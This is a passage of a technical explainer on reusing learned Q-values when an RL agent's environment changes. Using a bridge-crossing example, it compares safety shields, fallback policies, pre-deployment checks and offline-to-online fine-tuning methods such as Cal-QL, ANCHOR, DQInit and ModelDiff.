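| Ordinary | Correct | Goes back and forth | 0 | 0 |
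| Predictive, N = 1 | Correct | Takes the detour | 0 | 8.1 |
| Predictive, any N | Copied from training | Crosses the bridge | 20% | −10.8 |

In the last row, the safety model predicts that Cross always leads to End, as it did in training. The shield therefore never intervenes, and the agent is no safer than it would be without the shield. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the model predicts a safe crossing at any horizon.

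An engineer can't avoid this by counting outcomes in the training data. Jin and colleagues distinguish moves that are impossible from moves that could happen but have probability zero, and the safety model has to include the second kind. Someone therefore has to specify in the model that the bridge can collapse, even if it never has.

A safety model can also be too strict. If it still lists a fall as a possible outcome after someone has repaired the bridge, the agent loses 0.9 on every trip. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield built on outdated assumptions may block useful behavior or keep the agent from finishing its task. It proposes stating the assumptions explicitly, monitoring for violations and repairing the specification during operation. However, if the bridge has weakened, the agent would reveal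 the first violation only by falling.

Some shields learn their safety model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator set a maximum probability of breaking the safety rule. The shield tracks how much of this allowance is left and permits any mix of actions that stays within it. If the limit is 1% and the bridge fails 2% of the time, the agent may use the bridge on up to half of its trips.

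The shield can work without exact probabilities by calculating a range for each one from sampled transitions and assuming the worst value in that range. After 100 successful crossings, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, but a 95% upper limit is about 3%. Under the 1% rule, a shield using the simplest estimate would allow every crossing, while one using the upper limit would allow about a third of them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found in experiments that shields based on single estimates can violate the safety limit. The samples must still reflect the deployment environment. If the bridge was sound when they were collected but has since weakened, even thousands of crossings would give a narrow range around a failure rate that is now too low.

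*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a shield's safety model while a Q-learning agent explores. In most of its test environments, the agent committed about as many safety violations as it did with a shield that had the true model from the start. But each update can change which actions the shield blocks, which effectively puts the agent in a new environment where it has to adjust its values again.

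A shield can also allow for model error by intervening early. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that had met the safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new ones. The paper's shield predicts each patient's blood glucose with a learned model and discourages actions that would take it below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin above the clinical limit of 70. With two of the stronger algorithms, this raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%. The predictive check only makes risky actions less likely, so it gives no hard guarantee. Kwon and colleagues also switch it off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors in the readings made it overreact.

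### What the alternatives require

An engineer who can't supply a reliable safety model may be able to supply something else.

| Approach | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|
| Shield | Every outcome an action could have, and a safe action for each state |
| Hand-over to a default policy | What the training inputs looked like, and a default that copes with the new conditions |
| Choice among several trained policies | The value and risk of each policy in the new environment |
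| Safety margin fixed in training | A range of simulated environments that comes close to the real one |

### Handing over to a default policy

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) describes an agent that follows a learned policy only while conditions resemble those in training, and otherwise switches to a simple, trusted policy. The test case was video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality for every few seconds of video. The learned policy was a neural network called Pensieve, and the trusted policy was a widely tested rule called Buffer-Based.

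Rotman and colleagues compared three warning signs: network speeds unlike those in training, disagreement among five separately trained agents, and disagreement among five estimates of the same agent's value function. To avoid false alarms, the program handed over control only after several warnings in a row (three in the network speed test).

Rotman and colleagues tried 30 combinations in which the training and test conditions differed. Pensieve alone usually did worse than the default and sometimes worse than random choices. All three warning signs improved its average, median and worst results, but disagreement among agents was a poor signal. With that signal, Pensieve's average was still below that of random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that agents can learn different good policies, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. Checking the network speeds improved Pensieve's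 average and worst results the most.

In familiar conditions, every version with a hand-over did better than the default but worse than Pensieve alone, because false alarms sometimes made the agent stop using a good policy. A less sensitive alarm would reduce this loss of performance but react more slowly to real changes.

Even the sensitive setting is too slow for the bridge, because it requires three warnings and the agent crosses on its second move. More basically, there may be no warning at all. If the state description omits the weather, the agent can't tell a wet bridge from a dry one. Comparing five tables from separate training runs wouldn't help either, since the bridge was sound in every run and all five would give Cross a value of 10.

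### Choosing among several policies

Sometimes the environment stays the same and the safety requirement changes, as when people start walking under the bridge. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, address this case with a library of policies trained for different goals without regard to risk. At deployment, the operator specifies a risk, such as the chance of entering a forbidden area, and a weight c. For each policy j in the library, the program calculates

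score(s, a) = Q_j(s, a) − c · risk_j

where Q_j(s, a) is the value of taking action a in the new task and then following policy j, and risk_j is the overall risk of policy j. The agent takes the action with the highest score under any policy, without further training. The operator can also set a limit and exclude policies whose risk exceeds it.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a new goal without touching a barrier that was not there in training. TRAM cut the failure rate from 85% to 26%. In a navigation task, it cut the chance of hitting a barrier from 50.2% to 20.9%.

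An agent can lose most of its performance when it is made safer. In a separate version of the navigation task, TRAM with a high value of c hit the barrier in 8.6% of episodes but reached the goal in only 10%. With a lower c, it reached the goal in 63% and hit the barrier in 36%. A policy trained on the new task for about 40 minutes did better on both measures than TRAM with the lower c, reaching the goal in 99.7% of episodes and hitting the barrier in 24%.

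The main objection is that the penalty applies to a whole policy rather than to the action the agent is about to take. Suppose the library contains one policy that always takes the bridge and another that always takes the detour, and the operator defines risk as the chance of using the bridge. The detour policy has a risk of zero. But its value for taking Short once is 9, because Cross is the only action available at Bridge in the original task. Short therefore scores 9 with no penalty and Long scores 8.1, so the agent takes the bridge however large c is, even if the bridge policy is excluded.

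If the program considered only the action each policy would choose, any c above 0.9 would send the agent on the detour. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that switching between policies can create risks that no single policy has, and they don't claim to guarantee a hard safety limit. Their main analysis also assumes that the transitions are still the ones the policies were learned on. If the bridge has weakened, someone has to estimate the values and risks again.

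### A margin fixed in training

An engineer can also build in caution before the agent leaves the simulator. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train a policy in many versions of a simulator with different physical properties. During training, the program compares the next states that these versions predict and adds a penalty to the safety cost:

adjusted cost = cost + λ · disagreement

Disagreement is the variance of the predictions, and λ sets the size of the margin. The policy must keep its total adjusted cost below a limit, so it learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. As and colleagues prove that the policy also meets the limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the possible effect of the simulators' errors.

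On a real four-legged robot, policies trained with SPiDR completed every trial without falling. Policies trained with RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under uncertainty, followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU ran with its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Policies from ordinary training across varied simulators stayed within the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it on the real robot.

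The margin may keep the agent away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, which As and colleagues concede can reduce reward. Its size is also hard to choose. Tangri and Calliess (2026) tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each environment when they used it in a comparison in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*.

A more serious problem is that all the simulators can share the same error about the bridge. Training would favor the detour if the bridge were weak in half of them, because the disagreement would be large, but if it were sound in all of them, the disagreement and the margin would both be zero. An engineer who already has an ordinary Q-table would also have to train again, because the penalty changes which policy is best.

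### Checks before deployment

Someone about to deploy a copied table can do several checks without letting the agent act in the new environment:

1. Go through the conditions under which the training values remain correct, and mark any that may have changed or that nobody can confirm. An unconfirmed condition needs the same precautions as a broken one.
2. Look up the visit counts for every new start state and for the routes the agent would take if a shield blocked its usual one. In the earlier training run of 60 episodes, the table was least accurate on the detour, exactly where a shielded agent would need it.
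3. Ask people who know the new environment what could go wrong, and add those outcomes to the safety model even if training never produced them. Then break the bridge in a simulator without changing the Q-table, and see whether the shield intervenes.
4. Test the fallback controller on its own from every state the agent could start in or end up in. Stopping is safe for a robot in a corridor but not on a railway crossing.
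5. Block the best route in the simulator and run the shielded agent with a limit on the number of steps. If it gets stuck, increase the horizon or the number of planning updates.
6. Decide who or what takes over if the agent meets unfamiliar inputs, and record every intervention by the shield. Frequent interventions suggest that something has changed, but a shield with the wrong model may never intervene at all.
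7. Keep an untouched copy of the table. If the agent will go on learning, reset the visit counts that control its step sizes. If it won't, compare its rewards with the values in the table, since a shield won't notice a toll.

If a safe policy already operates in the new environment, its logs can be used to test a new policy more directly. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, estimates from these logs how often the new policy would cause harm. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the safe policy would, and less weight to the others.

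Suppose the existing policy takes the bridge in 5% of episodes, and the copied table would take it every time. Each logged bridge trip then gets a weight of 20, and detours get 0. If 1,000 episodes include 50 bridge trips, 10 of which end in a fall, the estimated chance of a fall is 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 20%.

Dejavu approves the new policy only if an upper confidence limit on its average safety cost is below the operator's limit. The confidence limit remains valid however often the engineer checks it, so the engineer can keep collecting data until the policy passes. In three simulated tasks with 20 runs each, Tangri and Calliess allowed at most a 10% chance that any policy in a series of updates would be unsafe. Dejavu stayed within that 10% and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe, including SPiDR.

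The test doesn't depend on the accuracy of the simulator, but it needs a lot of data. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, even a bridge that never failed would need at least about 12,000 logged episodes on average, with about 600 crossings, to pass at a limit of 1% and a 5% risk of error. The method also caps the weights, and a cap that is too low makes it underestimate the risk. With a cap of 10 in the example above, the estimated chance of a fall would be 10% instead of 20%. An engineer can detect this from the average weight, which should be 1 but would be 0.5.

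Dejavu also assumes the environment stays the same between the logged episodes and deployment. If the existing policy always takes the detour, its logs contain no crossings, so the engineer can't tell from them whether the bridge is safe. The engineer then has to inspect the bridge or keep the agent off it.

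## Do the answers change when a neural network replaces the table?

A table needs an entry for every action in every state, which is impractical for backgammon or for a robot that sees through a camera. For such tasks, the agent computes values with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a description of the state and returns a value for each action. An engineer can start a new agent from learned values by copying the weights into the new agent's network.

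When a neural network replaces the table, states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. The network also returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in training.

### One update changes many values

Suppose a tiny network computes the value of Cross as u + v and the value of Continue at Detour2 as u + w. The values share the weight u because both states are one step from End. After training, u is 10 and the other two weights are 0, so both values are correct at 10. The bridge then fails, and the target for Cross is −100, which is 110 below its value. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers u and v by 11 each. Cross falls to −12, but Continue at Detour2 also falls, to −1, although nothing has changed on the detour and a table would have kept its value at 10.

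Shared weights can also prevent learning from converging. In a standard example, a network with one weight x estimates the value of one state as x and the value of the next as 2x, and the episode ends after the second state. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8x, and an update with α = 0.1 multiplies x by 1.08. An update for the second state multiplies it by 0.6. If the agent updates only the first state, a weight of 1 grows to about 2,200 in 100 updates. The weight also grows without limit if the agent keeps updating both states but updates the first seven times as often. A table would converge in that case, so Watkins and Dayan's guarantee of convergence from any starting values doesn't extend to networks.

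The second difference makes gaps in training harder to find. If cracks appear in the bridge, a table that distinguishes cracked bridges from sound ones has an entry for the new state with a visit count of zero. A network may return a value near 10 for the cracked bridge because it looks like the sound one, and the network stores no visit count that would reveal the problem.

Copied weights can still be useful. Rusu and colleagues trained networks on the basic versions of three Atari games, then continued training them on variants of those games for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the original training. Starting from the copied weights helped in most cases. These results come from the best three agents in each search over training settings, so copied weights might help less without such tuning.

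### Why performance can drop as soon as the agent starts learning online

Inherited values can hurt performance even if the environment hasn't changed. In offline reinforcement learning, a network learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, without acting. When the agent then starts acting and continues learning online, its performance often collapses at first.

One cause is a precaution in the offline training. A network can give actions that are missing from the recordings values that are far too high, and no experience corrects them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a penalty to the training objective:

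average Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

Training the network to reduce this penalty lowers the values of actions the recordings don't support. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this can leave the learned values far below the returns the agent would get.

Suppose such training leaves Short at 2 and Long at 1. The order is right, so a frozen agent would still choose the faster route. But if a learning agent explores Long, and the later values on the detour are correct, the update target is 8.1. With α = 0.5, Long rises to 4.55, and the agent now prefers the slower route. The same can happen in a table when the best action's entry is too low.

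Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, Cal-QL, replaces Q(s, a) in the first average with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that made the recordings. The penalty then stops lowering a value once it is below that level. If the recordings contained both routes equally often, V_ref(Start) would be 8.55, and a value for Short near that level would stay above the 8.1 for Long.

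Across 11 simulated robot tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during online learning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL helped most when the recordings covered a narrow range of behavior. With broad recordings, CQL's values were already on about the right scale.

These agents kept training on the old recordings as well as on new experience. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens without the recordings. In a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's recovered but ended hardly higher than it started. The values still fitted the new experience, but their errors on the old recordings grew, much as the weight x grows when the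 agent neglects the second state. The agent's first trips also led to state-action pairs that offline training had deliberately undervalued, and those low values entered the targets for earlier states.

Zhou and colleagues propose a warm-up in which the agent follows its frozen policy for 5,000 steps to collect experience. The agent then learns from this and later experience with an ordinary online algorithm, without the conservative penalty. On a real robot inserting a peg, successes rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. In simulation, performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly.

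### How well the remedies hold up

More recent tests suggest that correcting the values is not enough. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) discarded the recordings and varied the length of the warm-up, the number of updates per step and the strength of Cal-QL's penalty. None of these variations reliably prevented the early collapse. Penalising changes to the value network slowed those changes, but performance still collapsed.

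Their own method, ANCHOR, keeps the policy close to its starting point. The policy maximises

average Q(s, a) − β · KL(new policy, old policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight β falls to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task. After 400,000 steps, average success over six tasks was 96% with ANCHOR, 84% with Zhou and colleagues' method, 69% with Cal-QL and 62% with CQL. Cho and colleagues tuned ANCHOR's settings for each task but mostly used existing settings for the other methods, which may have widened the gap. ANCHOR also did little for an agent whose old policy almost never succeeded.

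*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) also attributes part of the failure to the policy. Some agents learn partly by imitating recorded behavior. Once the old recordings are gone, such an agent imitates its own limited new experience and loses what it had learned. Freezing the imitated behavior gave substantially better results.

Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) question whether the old values are worth keeping. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, they gave agents the same trained policy and either a trained value network or a randomly initialized one. In six manipulation tasks, the trained values helped little or not at all, and sometimes hurt. They argue that offline training estimates the value of continuing with the old policy, which differs from Q*. They found a mismatch even when the old policy almost always succeeded.

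*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old policy but briefly trains a new value network on the old data before online learning begins. This matched or beat the usual approach in most of the paper's tests. Old values can also do harm in a table. In the paper's 16-state tabular example, which used deliberately misleading old data, inherited values stayed less accurate than new ones throughout online learning.

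Zhou and colleagues, however, found that inherited values sped up learning in maze tasks, where the recordings covered many situations. But *SMAC* (2026) reports rapid unlearning even with a dataset large enough to learn an optimal policy. Cal-QL also remains in use, as the first stage of training for a robot-control model in *FORCE* (2026).

Most of this work keeps the same task before and after the switch. Nakamoto and colleagues list changed tasks as future work, and Cho and colleagues did not test changing dynamics or hard safety constraints. If the bridge had also weakened, the agent would have to cope with both that change and the early drop.

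### DQInit: blending old tables into a network

Mehimeh (2025), in *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoids copying weights. The method, DQInit, divides the state space into cells and trains a small Q-table alongside the network in each past task. For a new task, it combines these tables into one table of starting values, Q_old. The agent then uses

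Q_blend(s, a) = K(s, a) · Q_new(s, a) + (1 − K(s, a)) · Q_old(s, a)

where Q_new comes from the new network and K measures how well the agent knows that action in that cell:

K(s, a) = (N / m)ᵖ

N is the number of visits, m is the number at which the agent treats the action as known, and p controls how quickly K rises. Each cell keeps its inherited values until the agent has visited it often enough, even if the first visit comes late in training.

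With Mehimeh's settings for mountain car, m = 100 and p = 10, most of the shift comes late. The weight on the agent's own estimate is only 0.1% after 50 visits and reaches 50% at about 93. If the bridge always failed, a greedy agent choosing actions by the blended values would fall 63 times before switching to the detour, even if its network learned the true value of −90 for Short after one fall. With Mehimeh's settings for a pole-balancing task, m = 20 and p = 1, it would switch after one fall.

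Besides choosing actions this way, the agent can train its network to match the blended values, or train its policy to resemble the one implied by the old table. Combining all three gave the most stable results.

Mehimeh tested DQInit on mountain car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart). Each environment had 30 past tasks and 30 new ones, with small changes in the physics, such as the length of the pole. The two baselines were Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, which initially lets an expert policy choose some of the actions, and policy distillation, which trains the agent to imitate the average of several experts. Jump-Start began better than DQInit on CartPole but later lost its advantage. Distillation did about as well as DQInit on mountain car but settled on a worse policy on Acrobot and learned slowly on CartPole.

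In a separate test on ten CartPole tasks, the agents with m = 20 and p = 1 averaged 197 out of 200 in the last 100 episodes. By then, their own estimates had an average weight of about 88%. With m = 100, the score was the same but the weight was only 52%, so agents could score well while still relying on the old table.

Mehimeh also compared three ways of combining the old tables, including MaxQInit. All three improved early performance, and their ranking broadly matched earlier results with tables. This supports the analogy between tables and networks, but the evidence comes from only three simple tasks whose old and new versions were similar.

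### ModelDiff: using the difference between tasks

An engineer who knows exactly how the rewards have changed can correct the old values before using them. Liu, Jeong and colleagues, in *ModelDiff*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, assume that both tasks have the same states, actions and transitions. Their method calculates how much the reward change alters the value of continuing with the old policy, and adds this to the old value:

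Q_bound(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + Q_diff(s, a)

This is a lower bound on the new Q*, since the best policy does at least as well as the old one. With the toll of 2 described earlier, Q_diff is −2 for Cross, −1.8 for Short and zero on the detour. The bound for Short is therefore below the bound for Long before the agent has ever paid the toll.

During learning, the agent uses the larger of the ordinary target and the bound:

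target = max(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), Q_bound(s, a))

If the old policy is bad in the new task, the bound is low and rarely affects learning. Liu and colleagues prove that this change preserves convergence to Q* when the agent averages exactly over all possible outcomes before taking the maximum, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

The learning algorithm takes the maximum for each sampled outcome instead, which can hide risks. Suppose the bridge fails on 5% of crossings in both tasks, and a fall has no penalty in the old task but a penalty of 100 in the new one. Cross is worth 4.5 in the new task, which is also its bound. A fall should give a target of −100, but the algorithm raises it to the bound of 4.5. The average target is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 9.725, so Short appears to be worth about 8.75. The agent keeps using the bridge, although Short is actually worth 4.05 and the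 detour 8.1.

Liu and colleagues tested ModelDiff in simulations of water reservoirs, power generation and moving an object, running each experiment ten times. They compared it with learning from scratch, copying the old value network, and a method that sometimes follows the old policy. When the tasks were similar, all three transfer methods beat learning from scratch, and ModelDiff was the fastest. When the old policy was harmful, ModelDiff did about as well as learning from scratch, while the other two transfer methods did worse in all three simulations. In the object task, where the two goals had swapped rewards, the agent with copied values got stuck.

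ModelDiff needs a model of both tasks, and it doesn't apply if the bridge itself has become less reliable, because that changes the transitions.

### Starting every action at the same value

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, remove the old preference between actions. A large language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes a set of rules for the task. A network learns to imitate those rules, and a second network, V, learns the average return that the imitator gets from each observation. The new agent starts with

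Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a

where o is what the agent observes. It begins with an estimate of which situations are promising but no preferred action. When it tries an action that leads somewhere promising, the target for that action rises.

In a table, this start would be equivalent to starting from zeros and adding shaping rewards with V as the potential, by Wiewiora's proof. The equivalence doesn't hold for copied weights, because later updates change V's contribution in many states at once.

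Kadkol and Wong used a small grid world where the agent had to find a key, open a door and pick up a box. They started with good rules for eight sub-skills and replaced one or two with random actions. An agent that inherited action values from these flawed rules started well, but its return fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps. With one faulty sub-skill, it recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps. An agent with equal starting values began near zero but reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps in most of these cases. With the hardest pair of faults, it reached only about 0.6. An agent without help stayed near zero throughout.

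The agents also followed the flawed rules for some of their exploratory moves, so the starting values don't explain the whole advantage over learning without help.

### Which tabular results carry over

Results about Q* itself don't depend on how the agent stores its values, so a change in transitions changes Q* by the same amount whether the agent uses a table or a network. Results about learning may not hold for a network, because most of their proofs assume that each entry is updated separately, and many also rely on counts of visits to each entry.

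| Result for tables | Status for neural networks |
|---|---|
| The limits on how much Q* can change between environments | Still true, because they describe the tasks |
| Singh and Yee's limit on the greedy policy's loss | Still true if the error is within ε in every state, which is very hard to check |
| A shield with a correct safety model prevents violations whatever the values are | Still true if the shield checks every action |
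| Undervaluing the best action can make a learning agent abandon it | Supported by Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments |
| Inherited values can be worse than starting from scratch | Supported by Liu and colleagues' experiments |
| Q-learning converges from any starting values | False in general |
| Optimistic starting values limit regret or mistakes | An analogy, with some support from Mehimeh's tests |
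| Resetting visit counts speeds up correction | An analogy, since a network usually has no separate step size for each state and action |
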